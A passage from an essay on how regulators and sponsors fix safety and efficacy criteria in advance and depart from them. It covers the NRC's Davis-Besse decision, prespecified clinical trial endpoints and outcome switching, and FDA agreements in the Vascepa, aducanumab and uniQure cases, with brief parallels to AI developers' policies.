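Section 50.59 gives the company the most freedom. Its engineers answer eight questions about a planned change, such as whether it would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident, make a new type of accident possible, or depart from an approved method of calculation. If any answer is yes, or if the change affects the technical specifications, the company must apply for an amendment. This is the closest nuclear parallel to an AI developer revising its own policy, though the company cannot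 revise the test. Having to approve each of thousands of small changes would overwhelm the NRC, but the people who answer the questions want the change, and the public sees only a summary afterwards. The owner of the San Onofre plant in California replaced its steam generators largely under Section 50.59. A tube in one of the new generators leaked in January 2012, and the owner permanently closed the plant in 2013. Critics argued that such a large redesign had required an amendment.

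### Davis-Besse: the draft order

In 2001 the NRC let Davis-Besse run past an inspection date without using any of these routes. It did not need one, because the date came from a bulletin that recommended inspections but did not require them, as the inspector general noted.

The lid of the Davis-Besse reactor was a steel dome about six inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine metal tubes, called nozzles, passed through it to carry the control rod machinery. The cooling water contained boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel. In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant found cracks that ran about 165 degrees around two such nozzles. If a crack extends most of the way around a nozzle, the pressure can eject the nozzle and let coolant escape through the hole.

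In August 2001 the NRC issued a bulletin asking the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or to explain why they could safely wait. The staff had picked the date because it gave companies five months to book scarce inspection equipment. By late November every plant in the group except Davis-Besse had inspected its nozzles, agreed to do so, or received a short extension. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

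Samuel Collins, then head of the NRC's reactor office, sent the commissioners a draft shutdown order on 21 November. All six other plants built by the same manufacturer had found leaking, cracked nozzles, and three had found cracks running around a nozzle. In 2000, FirstEnergy had looked at only 45 of Davis-Besse's 69 nozzles because boric acid deposits hid the rest. Collins concluded that the plant was very probably leaking already and so violating its technical specifications. The NRC's lawyers had no objection to the order.

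On 27 November a senior NRC manager phoned FirstEnergy, told it about the order and asked what it could offer instead. FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, to run the reactor 7°F cooler until then, and to assign an operator to start the emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The next day an NRC manager called a meeting of 12 to 16 staff and asked them to choose between the offer and the order. Three voted for the order. The manager then asked whether they expected a nozzle to be ejected, or another serious event to occur, before 16 February. Everyone agreed this was unlikely, and Collins dropped the order.

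The two votes were on different questions. The NRC may order a shutdown when it lacks reasonable assurance that the public is protected, and a person can lack that assurance and still think an accident is unlikely in the next few weeks. The three told Collins that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal dissent. But Steven Long, a risk analyst who had disagreed with the decision, later told the commissioners that others had misdescribed how much he disagreed (Long, 2003, *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision*).

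### What the inspection found

FirstEnergy shut the plant down on 16 February 2002 and found cracks in five nozzles. Nine cracks went through the metal, but they ran lengthwise, and the only crack running around a nozzle was just over an inch long. The cracking was milder than the NRC staff had predicted.

In March, during repairs, workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid beside one nozzle. Leaking boric acid had eaten through all six inches of steel over several years. Only the stainless steel lining, about three eighths of an inch thick, still held back the cooling water. The lining was not designed to take the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking.

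NRC inspectors at the plant knew about boric acid on the lid and about air monitors clogged with it, but did not realise what these meant. The NRC also inspected FirstEnergy less because it had rated the company a good performer. FirstEnergy had given the NRC misleading information. In 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the agency.

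### The argument over the decision

The inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the staff had accepted the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The report also found that the staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before acting. GAO called this a Catch-22, because only a shutdown could provide the proof.

The commissioners rejected most of this in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), which the NRC's chairman wrote on their behalf. He argued that the bulletin had invited companies to justify a later date, and FirstEnergy had done so. The expert staff had agreed unanimously that the delay was safe, and the inspection had confirmed their predictions about the cracks. Nobody had known about the corrosion, so he called condemning the decision because of it "Monday-morning quarterbacking". He also denied that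 an order needed absolute proof. An order required a known leak only if it was based on a violation of the specifications, and the draft order was based on the lack of reasonable assurance.

The defence is right that the NRC broke no criterion and that its staff could not fairly be blamed for missing a cavity they had no reason to expect. The NRC later pointed out that an inspection on 31 December would have found the same corrosion, but it would have found it about seven weeks earlier, and the plant ran for those weeks with only the lining in place. Meserve's answer on proof is less convincing, because several staff members told the inspector general that they were unwilling to act without proof.

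Aides to the commissioners also asked why running on 5 January would be worse than running on 31 December, and the staff had no good answer. The 72-hour repair limit is open to the same objection, since hour 73 is hardly more dangerous than hour 72. Crews obey that limit anyway because it is in the licence and they don't have to defend it again each time. The bulletin's date was only a request, so the staff had to defend it while FirstEnergy was arguing for a different one.

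GAO and the NRC also disagreed about what the risk estimate meant. The NRC had put the chance of a nozzle failing at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such a failure would damage the core at 1 in 370. Multiplied, these give 1 in 18,500 per year. NRC guidance normally rules out any change that adds more than 1 in 100,000 per year, so GAO found the risk about five times too high. The NRC replied that the plant would run in this condition for only about seven weeks, which brought the average over a whole year down to about 1 in 200,000. (Simple multiplication gives nearer 1 in 140,000, which is still inside the limit.)

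The NRC's method makes some sense, because a risk that lasts for less time is less likely to cause harm. But almost any danger can pass if the period is short enough. GAO pointed to a stricter limit of 1 in 2 million that the NRC applies when a company wants longer repair times, and the NRC replied that this limit did not apply to the decision. Neither figure allowed for the corrosion, which GAO's consultants thought was the main reason the estimate was too low.

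All of this was harder to settle because the staff kept no minutes or attendance list for the meeting on 28 November and did not write down their reasons until December 2002. Meserve accepted the criticism of the record-keeping. GAO looked for evidence of whether money had driven the decision and found nothing in the files to support or refute the inspector general's view. An exemption or an amendment would have required written reasons at the time.

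GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance for deciding when to shut a plant down. The NRC refused, arguing that the technical specifications and other rules already covered the vast majority of cases and that its most senior managers should decide the rest. It did, however, order all plants of this type in February 2003 to follow new inspection requirements for their reactor lids, so that crews no longer had to rely on a water balance that could miss a leak of 36 gallons a day.

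## Endpoints named before a trial's results are seen

Researchers testing a drug can swap one question for another, much as an NRC manager did at the meeting about Davis-Besse. If the drug did not prevent deaths, they can check whether it prevented heart attacks, then hospital visits, then chest pain in patients under 60. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug in the United States, therefore expects a company to choose its question before seeing the data.

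### The arithmetic of many outcomes

In a typical trial, researchers assign patients at random to a new drug or to a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks the same. Even if the drug does nothing, the two groups will differ a little by luck. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if luck alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. A useless drug therefore has a 5% chance of a significant result on any one outcome.

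Suppose researchers measure 20 independent outcomes, each with a 95% chance of correctly showing no difference. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false result. Some false results would make the drug look harmful. The chance of at least one false benefit, at 2.5% per outcome, is about 40%. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) counts only false benefits, and gives about 5% for two outcomes, 7% for three and 22% for ten. Real outcomes are usually related, since people who have heart attacks are also more likely to die, and this tends to lower the figure. But researchers can also divide patients by age, dose or length of treatment, and each division adds another chance of a false result.

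In ISIS-2, a trial of about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks published in 1988, aspirin clearly reduced deaths overall. To show how subgroup results can mislead, the researchers also divided the patients by star sign, and aspirin appeared to do slight harm to those born under Gemini or Libra.

One remedy is to test each of the 20 outcomes at 0.25% instead of 5%, which brings the overall chance of a false result back to just under 5%. A real benefit then has to be larger, or the trial bigger, to pass. Researchers can also rank the outcomes and test the second only if the drug succeeds on the first, or they can judge the trial on a single outcome and treat the rest as supporting evidence. These methods work only if the researchers choose them before seeing the results. If a company reports one good outcome and leaves out the other 19, readers cannot correct for tests they don't know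 about.

A trial that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one, so it does not show that there is none. This also matters for trials of AI uplift, where the developer may prefer to find no effect.

For decades the FDA usually wanted two successful trials. Cytel's *FDA's New Default* repeats the calculation that a useless drug with a 2.5% chance of passing one trial has about a 0.06% chance of passing both. Makary and Prasad (2026), writing as leaders of the FDA, argued against relying so heavily on a second trial and listed a hypothesis fixed in advance as one of the other signs of a credible result. Fixing the hypothesis in advance matters more when there is only one trial.

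### What a company settles before the data come in

A trial's primary endpoint is the outcome that determines whether the trial succeeds, and researchers name it before anyone sees the results. Some trials have two or more primary endpoints, with a rule for combining them. A full definition covers what the researchers will measure, how and when. "Less pain" is too vague, but "the change after 12 weeks in a patient's own rating of pain, on a scale from 0 to 10" is specific enough.

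Many endpoints are proxies, which drug researchers call surrogate endpoints. They save time, because a drug can lower blood pressure in weeks while its effect on strokes takes years to appear. They can also be misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial counted deaths and cardiac arrests. It found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but that more than twice as many patients died on them as on a placebo.

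The statistical analysis plan fixes how statisticians will treat the data. Suppose a patient in the pain trial drops out after eight weeks. The statisticians could use the last rating, assume that the pain came back, or leave the patient out. Each choice is defensible but may give a different result, so the company has to choose one before it finds out which favours the drug. It normally finishes the plan before "database lock", the point after which nobody may alter the data.

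Blinding means keeping people from knowing who got the drug. A doctor who knows that a patient had the placebo may take a cough more seriously. Blinding also keeps staff from changing an endpoint or dropping an analysis to suit the results, since they do not know which group is doing better, though they can still make such changes for other reasons.

A 1997 law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public American registry where researchers enter a trial's design and the outcomes it will measure. Several years later, many leading medical journals made advance registration a condition of publishing a trial. Anyone can look up earlier versions of an entry, so outsiders can check whether it has been changed.

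Companies and doctors also want to look at results early, since it would be wrong to keep giving patients a placebo after the drug has clearly worked. But each look adds to the risk of a false positive. If statisticians test the data five times, each at the 5% level, a useless drug will show a significant difference at least once in about 14% of trials. They therefore set stopping boundaries, which are stricter thresholds for each look that keep the total risk at the planned level. Usually an independent data monitoring committee sees the unblinded figures and tells the company only whether to stop or continue.

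Even with an endpoint named in advance, researchers must decide how to count patients who depart from the treatment plan. Suppose 100 patients take a new painkiller and 100 take a placebo, and after 12 weeks 60 in each group have little pain. But 10 of the 60 in the painkiller group and 30 of the 60 in the placebo group had switched to a stronger drug. If the researchers count everyone by how they ended up, the result is 60 to 60 and the new drug has failed. If they count switching as a failure, it is 50 to 30 and the drug has worked. They could also estimate how the switchers would have fared without the stronger drug, but that requires assumptions about something that never happened.

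None of these answers is wrong, because each answers a different question. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, addressed the problem in an addendum to E9, its guideline on trial statistics. The addendum, which the FDA published in 2021, calls for companies to define an "estimand", an exact description of the effect the trial is meant to estimate. The estimand specifies the treatments compared, the patients, the variable measured, the summary figure, and how the analysis will handle events such as switching treatment. In the painkiller trial, the company would have to choose between 60 to 60 and 50 to 30 before it knew either score.

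### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial

In June 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, the FDA told developers what a successful trial would look like. Efficacy is the share of illness that a vaccine prevents, so it is 50% if 100 people fall ill in the placebo group and 50 in an equally large vaccine group. FDA's *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) recommends measured efficacy of at least 50%, with the lower end of the confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data) above 30%. The second condition reduces the chance that a vaccine passes by luck. If only four people fell ill in the placebo group and two in the vaccine group, measured efficacy would also be 50%, but the evidence would be very weak.

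The FDA also found that no surrogate endpoint, such as antibodies in the blood, was yet good enough, so it recommended that companies count people who caught the virus or fell ill. The recommendations were not binding, and a company could propose another approach.

Pfizer, the American company that ran the trial with BioNTech of Germany, planned to recruit about 44,000 people and give half of them the vaccine. The first primary endpoint was COVID-19 occurring from seven days after the second dose in people with no sign of earlier infection. According to FDA's *Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document*, a case needed at least one of nine listed symptoms and a positive test within four days of the symptomatic period. The test result had to come from a central laboratory or, if that was impossible, from one of three named tests. The tenfold condition in EcoHealth's grant did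 not specify measurement in such detail.

The statisticians' calculation depended mainly on the share of all cases that fell in the vaccine group. If a vaccine prevents 30% of cases, there are 70 cases in the vaccine group for every 100 in a placebo group of equal size, so about 41% of all cases (70 of 170) are among vaccinated people. Success at the end of the trial required a probability above 98.6% that the true efficacy was over 30%. At earlier analyses, the probability had to be above 99.5%. In its protocol, *A Phase 1/2/3, Placebo-Controlled, Randomized, Observer-Blind, Dose-Finding Study*, Pfizer worked out what these thresholds meant in practice.

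| Total cases at the look | Most cases in the vaccine group for success | Efficacy at that split | Vaccine-group cases that would suggest giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 76.9% | 15 |
| 62 | 15 | 68.1% | 26 |
| 92 | 25 | 62.7% | 35 |
| 120 | 35 | 58.8% | No boundary |
| 164 (final) | 53 | 52.3% | Not applicable |

The boundary is strictest at the start, when chance has the most influence. Even at the end, a vaccine with a measured efficacy of exactly 50% would have narrowly failed, because the 30% condition was the harder of the two to meet in a trial of this size. Pfizer described the boundaries as non-binding, so it could continue the trial after the results crossed one.

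Pfizer never carried out the look at 32 cases, which critics outside the company had argued were too few for a decision that would affect millions of healthy people. It removed the look in Amendment 9 to the protocol, dated 29 October 2020. Pfizer's *Final Analysis Interim Report* (2020) gives only "operational reasons" for the change. Pfizer also said that its laboratory had left swabs untested while the company discussed the change with the FDA. By the time the laboratory had caught up, there were 94 cases, so Pfizer skipped the look at 62 as well.

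That interim analysis used data up to 4 November. Of the 94 cases, 90 were in the placebo group and four in the vaccine group, according to *FDA weighs its first coronavirus vaccine* (2020). Pfizer announced success on 9 November, six days after the US presidential election, and President Trump accused the FDA of holding back the news.

The records mostly support the change. Pfizer made it in a dated, numbered amendment before anyone had analysed efficacy. Apart from a designated few, its staff did not know who had received the vaccine. A separate unblinded team was already checking severe cases for safety, so some people had seen part of the data. Dropping an interim analysis also gives an ineffective vaccine one fewer chance to pass, and Pfizer kept the 99.5% and 98.6% thresholds, although it could have argued for lower ones. The change delayed the result, because a vaccine this effective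 would almost certainly have passed an analysis at 32 cases, perhaps a week or two sooner.

The final analysis came at 170 cases, with eight in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Infection Control Today's *FDA Shares Phase 3 Pfizer COVID-19 Vaccine Data* reports 95% efficacy, with an interval from 90.3% to 97.6%. If the vaccine had been only 30% effective, about 70 of the 170 cases would have been in the vaccine group.

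Some of Pfizer's choices did affect the figure. Counting from the first dose, the trial had 50 cases in the vaccine group against 275 in the placebo group, which gives 82%. Both figures are correct, since the first covers people who had completed the course and the second covers everyone from the day they started it. Pfizer also left out participants who had broken the protocol in important ways, 311 in the vaccine group and 60 in the placebo group. These exclusions could have made little difference. Fewer than 1% of the placebo group had fallen ill, so even if the vaccine had given those 311 people no protection, they would have added about three cases, and the vaccine could have had dozens more and still passed.

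Pfizer's trial provided much less evidence about severe illness. The FDA had urged companies to make trials large enough to test protection against it separately, but Pfizer made it a secondary endpoint. Only four severe cases occurred after the second dose, one in the vaccine group and three in the placebo group, which was too few to establish whether the vaccine prevented severe illness.

Pfizer had a separate rule for stopping the trial on safety grounds. Some experimental vaccines against related viruses had made the disease worse in animals, so the unblinded team compared severe cases in the two groups as they arrived. If the vaccine made no difference, each severe case would be equally likely to fall in either group. The rule was to stop the trial if, on that assumption, a split at least as bad for the vaccine as the one observed had a probability of 5% or less, and to raise an alert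 if the probability was under 11%. Four severe cases, all in the vaccine group, have a probability of 6.25% and would have raised the alert. A fifth in the vaccine group would have lowered the probability to about 3% and stopped the trial. The criterion was very clear, and the people applying it were not those who most wanted the trial to continue.

The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020. Meeting the efficacy criteria was necessary but not sufficient, because the FDA also required a median of at least two months of follow-up after the second dose and a judgement that the benefits outweighed the risks. The episode was an easy test of whether the FDA would keep to its criteria, since the result was 95% and the minimum was 50%. Regulators have not always kept to agreed criteria when the result was closer. The FDA later dropped the 50% figure from its guidance and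 asked instead that companies' efficacy estimates be "appropriately justified", according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*. In Kaplow's terms, it replaced a rule with a standard.

### Heart trials before and after registration

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) has paid for large heart trials since the 1970s. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 of these trials, which tested drugs or dietary supplements. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

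In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one, which they might have reported as the main result if they had been free to choose. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that without registration the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000. Researchers measure many things in a large trial, so luck alone could have produced a good number of those 12 benefits.

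Other changes might explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin accept that ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less for a new drug to add. NHLBI staff had also become more closely involved in running the trials. Perhaps researchers had run out of good new drugs. Kaplan and Irvin doubt this because the FDA had already approved the treatments, but their argument is weak for supplements such as vitamin E, which need no approval, and for drugs approved for other uses. A switch from placebos to effective comparison treatments is an unlikely cause, because the share of trials using placebos barely changed, from 60% to 64%. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, but their influence should have pushed results the other way.

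The choice of endpoint changed too. In about ten of the 17 early successes, researchers measured a proxy, such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery. Most of the later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and strokes, where success is harder to achieve. This change cannot fully explain the fall in successes, because among trials that counted such events, roughly seven of 14 succeeded before 2000 and only one of 21 afterwards.

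Registration probably accounts for part of the fall, but Kaplan and Irvin do not claim to have shown that it did. Their 55 trials could not have shown this, because registration arrived for all of them at once, along with everything else that changed around 2000. In nearly a quarter of the early papers, the researchers had not specified a primary outcome, so a reader could not have known whether they had switched it.

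### Outcomes that changed before publication

Registration only helps if somebody compares the registry with the published paper. In late 2015 a team at Oxford did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) report in *COMPare* that researchers had named 97 primary outcomes in advance and correctly reported 76% of them. In 13 trials at least one primary outcome was missing from the paper. Researchers also left out nearly half of the secondary outcomes and added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without telling readers that they were new.

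The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper openly declared the change. They added two outcomes to their own study after it had begun, and disclosed the additions.

All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a set of reporting standards that requires researchers to declare such changes. The team wrote a correction letter for each of the 58 trials that did not meet the standards, and the journals published 23 of them. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. The *Lancet* published most of the letters it received, after an average of five months. Editors at the *New England Journal* said they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report, and those at *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that a switch was acceptable if it did not affect the main results.

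The editors were partly right. The *New England Journal* had the best record on primary outcomes, with 96% reported correctly, and most of the faults elsewhere concerned secondary ones. More than half of the trials had no public protocol from before they began, so the team had to rely on registry entries, which editors regarded as less reliable. Goldacre and colleagues also did not assess whether any switch had misled doctors. But a reader who sees three favourable outcomes needs to know how many others the researchers tried, and the researchers could report this in one sentence. The registry exposed the changes, as intended, but the journals had not committed to any action when somebody found one.

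Later studies suggest that the problem persists. The largest careful comparison of primary outcomes alone in recent years is *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024), in which three reviewers checked 285 trials on diseases of the gut and liver. They found a major discrepancy in 76, or 27%. In 32 of these, researchers had measured the outcome at a different time from the one they registered. In 21 they had left out a registered primary outcome, and in 13 they had promoted a secondary outcome to primary. A change of timing can alter a trial's result, because a drug may work at eight weeks but not at 24.

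Older figures are similar. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026), a literature review, cites a 2009 study that found discrepancies in 46 of 147 trials (31%). The studies cover different diseases and define a discrepancy differently, so they cannot show a trend, but nothing in them suggests that registration has ended outcome switching. They also rarely establish whether the switches favoured the drug. Goldacre and colleagues cite a review that found eight studies of this question, in which switching favoured significant results about half the time.

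Some of the higher figures need careful interpretation. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* (2024) reports that in 27% of 466 papers, the primary outcomes did not match the registered ones at all. But researchers often publish several papers from one trial, and a second paper may properly report different outcomes. Only four papers gave a specific reason for a mismatch, which is harder to excuse.

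*Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (2026) finds high-impact changes to primary outcomes in 26 of 54 trials. Across all outcomes, though, the most common change was to clarify a definition, which is often an improvement.

A reader who compares a paper only with the latest version of its registry entry can miss most changes to the trial's primary outcome. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* (2025) followed 122 drug trials from first registration to publication. The primary outcome changed in the registry while the trial was under way in 71% of them, but changed between the last registered version and the paper in only 7%.

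Many of those changes may have been as reasonable as Pfizer's amendment, since doctors learned a lot about COVID-19 while the trials were running. The date of a change is public, but a registry entry does not normally show what the researchers had seen by then. Pfizer could point to blinded staff and a separate team that held the unblinded data. In a small trial, the same few doctors often treat the patients, collect the results and edit the registry entry, so an outsider has to rely on their account of what they had seen.

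## Agreements between drug sponsors and the FDA, and departures from them

A drug company can meet its endpoint and then find that the FDA has changed its mind about what the endpoint proves, or miss the endpoint and win approval on another measure. Most companies want to know in advance what result the agency will accept, because one pivotal trial, meaning a trial designed to support approval, costs between $30 million and $150 million, according to estimates cited in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026).

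### Settling the criteria beforehand

Companies usually test a drug in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety in a few dozen people, phase 2 tests for the right dose and early signs of benefit, and phase 3 provides the main evidence. At an end-of-phase-2 meeting, the company, which the FDA calls the sponsor, proposes an endpoint, a comparison group and a number of patients. FDA staff respond, and the agency writes minutes. Under federal regulations, the FDA must presume that a trial which follows an agreement from this meeting is adequately designed, unless a significant scientific development requires otherwise.

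The FDA still makes the final judgement. Its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) urges companies to discuss, no later than this meeting, how they will prove effectiveness, but adds that whether the evidence is sufficient will depend on the agency's review of the finished application.

Congress created a firmer arrangement in 1997, the special protocol assessment. FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* describes it as a way to agree on the design and size of a trial. Before the trial starts, the company submits its protocol with specific questions, which the agency aims to answer within 45 days. If they agree, the FDA puts the terms in writing. After the trial begins, the law allows the terms to change in only two ways. The company and the agency can agree to the change in writing, or the director of the FDA division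 reviewing the drug can find that a "substantial scientific issue" has emerged since testing began. According to FDA guidance, the issue must be essential to judging whether the drug is safe or works.

The procedure for departing from an agreement is well made, because it names who decides, requires a stated ground and leaves a written record. The agreement covers the trial's design but not the FDA's decision on approval, so the FDA can still reject a drug that meets the agreed endpoint but damages patients' livers. The procedure's weak point is the word "substantial" in the ground for departing, which the industry body BIO (2016) asked the FDA to explain further. The FDA has given examples of what counts, such as new data that cast doubt on the agreed endpoint.

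By 2018 the FDA had rescinded fewer than 1% of more than 1,000 special protocol assessment agreements, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Special Protocol Assessments*. That figure leaves out cases where the agency kept to the agreed design but judged the results more harshly than the company expected.

The best-known agreement that the FDA has rescinded was with Amarin, which makes Vascepa, a purified fish oil that lowers triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Amarin had agreed with the FDA to measure triglycerides in people already taking statins, and the trial succeeded. Meanwhile, large trials of other triglyceride-lowering drugs had failed to show that they prevent heart attacks. An advisory committee voted against wider use of Vascepa in October 2013, and the FDA then withdrew from the agreement. The agency told Amarin that it needed to see data showing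 fewer cardiovascular events, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty* recounts.

Amarin was already running a much larger trial that counted cardiovascular events. In 2018 it reported about a quarter fewer of them among people taking Vascepa, and the FDA approved the wider use in December 2019. Amarin had waited six years for a use that helped patients. But the trial it had agreed with the FDA had not shown this benefit, which was larger than the fall in triglycerides could explain. This suggests that the FDA was right to distrust triglycerides as a proxy. Other companies could see that the FDA would abandon a proxy only when outside evidence had undermined it.

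### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In 2015 Biogen began two phase 3 trials of it, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which had identical designs and each had about 1,640 patients in the early stages of the disease. The primary endpoint was the change after 78 weeks on an 18-point dementia scale, which a clinician scores after interviewing the patient and someone who knows the patient well.

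Biogen had planned an early look at the data, with a rule to stop for futility if the chance of success fell below 20%. The data collected up to late December 2018 met that condition, and Biogen stopped both trials on 21 March 2019. Up to this point, it had followed its rule as written.

But patients had kept attending visits during those three months, and in October 2019 Biogen announced an analysis of the larger dataset. In that analysis, the high dose succeeded in EMERGE but failed in ENGAGE.

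| Result at 78 weeks, high dose | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.74 points | 1.56 points |
| Average worsening on aducanumab | 1.35 points | 1.59 points |
| Difference in decline | 22% less | 2% more |
| Probability of a difference this large by luck | 1.2% | 83% |

Biogen argued that the futility calculation was wrong because it assumed that the drug would work equally well in both trials. It attributed the difference between the trials' results to dosing. In 2017 it had raised the top dose for patients with a gene variant that makes side effects more likely, and more patients in EMERGE had joined late enough to get the full course at the higher dose.

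This explanation is plausible, but Biogen found it after seeing the results. A dose effect also fits poorly with ENGAGE, where patients on the low dose did slightly better than those on the high dose. About 35% of high-dose patients developed brain swelling, against about 3% on placebo, so some patients and families could probably guess who was getting the drug. Those guesses could have affected the scores, which depend on what patients and families tell the clinician. Even in EMERGE the benefit was 0.39 points out of 18, less than many doctors think a patient would notice.

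The FDA's clinical reviewers found EMERGE persuasive, but its statistical reviewer did not think the two trials together showed a benefit. On 6 November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether they could reasonably take EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug worked. None voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, by switching to accelerated approval. This route lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, provided the company then runs a trial to confirm it. The surrogate was amyloid plaque on brain scans. The committee had not voted on using this surrogate, and at its meeting the head of the FDA's neuroscience office had said the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

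The FDA defended the approval by saying that the drug had consistently reduced plaque, that trials of similar antibodies linked plaque removal with slower decline, and that Congress had created accelerated approval for cases where some uncertainty remained and patients had few options. Advisory votes also do not bind the agency. These points are accurate, but the high dose removed about 59% of the plaque in ENGAGE and those patients did no better than the placebo group. The FDA therefore already had evidence from the same drug that the surrogate could improve without benefit to patients.

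Two House committees published the results of an 18-month investigation in December 2022. Their staff found that the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in the year from July 2019, many without a proper record. The FDA had worked with Biogen on a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. It had reviewed Biogen's Alzheimer's drug for nine months under the ordinary standard, then switched to accelerated approval after considering it for about three weeks. It approved the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although Biogen had tested it only in people in the early stages, and narrowed the label a month later. The FDA replied that it had based its decision on the scientific evidence, that frequent contact with companies was part of its job, and that its internal review had found the contacts appropriate.

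Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then largely refused to pay for aducanumab outside clinical trials. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial. Lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid plaque, slowed decline by 27% on the same scale in a large trial that met its primary endpoint, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023. That result makes amyloid look like a more reasonable surrogate than critics allowed in 2021. It does less to defend the FDA's procedure, because the agency chose the new measure only after the trials had given contradictory results on the agreed one and its advisers had rejected that evidence.

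### uniQure and the external control

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually kills people within 10 to 30 years of the first symptoms, and no approved drug slows it. The Dutch company uniQure makes AMT-130, a one-time gene therapy that surgeons inject deep into the brain. The company compared treated patients with an external control, a matched group of untreated people from Enroll-HD, a large study that follows Huntington's patients over time. In September 2025, uniQure reported that 12 patients on the high dose had declined 75% more slowly than the control group over three years.

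Six weeks later, according to uniQure (2025), the FDA no longer agreed that this comparison "may serve as the primary basis" for an application, as it had advised in November 2024. The company had given the FDA its protocols and analysis plans before running the analysis. In March 2026 uniQure (2026) reported that the FDA, in its final minutes, had rejected the external control and strongly recommended a randomised trial in which some patients would have sham surgery, an imitation of the operation.

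The FDA's side came mostly from a senior official who spoke to reporters anonymously and who called AMT-130 a "failed product", according to Erman and Singh of Reuters. The official did not dispute the 75% figure but said the untreated people were not a fair comparison, because Enroll-HD participants never believed they had been treated and so could not have had a placebo effect. The official also denied that the FDA had broken a promise. A search of the records had turned up no such commitment, according to BioSpace's *FDA Official Fires Back at UniQure, Doubles Down on Sham-Controlled Trial*, and the FDA "never makes such assurances", according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *uniQure and FDA Clash Over Regulatory Decision for Huntington's Disease Therapy* (2026).

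Both accounts may be literally accurate. Fierce Biotech's *UniQure shares crash 40% as FDA rejects early approval path* quotes uniQure's chief executive as saying that the agency had "stated in writing that we may use the data", and "may" is not a promise. CNN (2026) reported that the exchanges were part of the agency's routine advice on applications. A special protocol assessment would have settled what each side had agreed. Without one, uniQure had to argue about what the meeting minutes meant.

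The official had a good scientific argument. In the American study, surgeons gave 16 patients the therapy and 10 a sham operation, and the study found no benefit after 12 months, whereas the external comparison did. If the therapy worked that quickly, the sham comparison should perhaps have shown a benefit too, though with so few patients and a slow disease it could easily have missed a real effect.

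The FDA's timing is harder to defend. The 12-month comparison had ended by 2023, so it was not a new issue when the agency gave its advice in November 2024. The official also said that the FDA had "never in 25 years" accepted this kind of design for Huntington's disease. If so, the staff could have told uniQure that at the start. Instead, in April 2025, they gave the therapy a Breakthrough designation, a status meant to speed up promising drugs, based partly on the same comparison.

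uniQure objected that a sham trial would keep patients under anaesthetic for up to 12 hours for no benefit. The official answered that the control group would need only "one to three nicks" in the scalp. The Huntington's Disease Society of America raised a broader objection, that patients in a control group would lose abilities they could never recover and might become too ill for the treatment to help.

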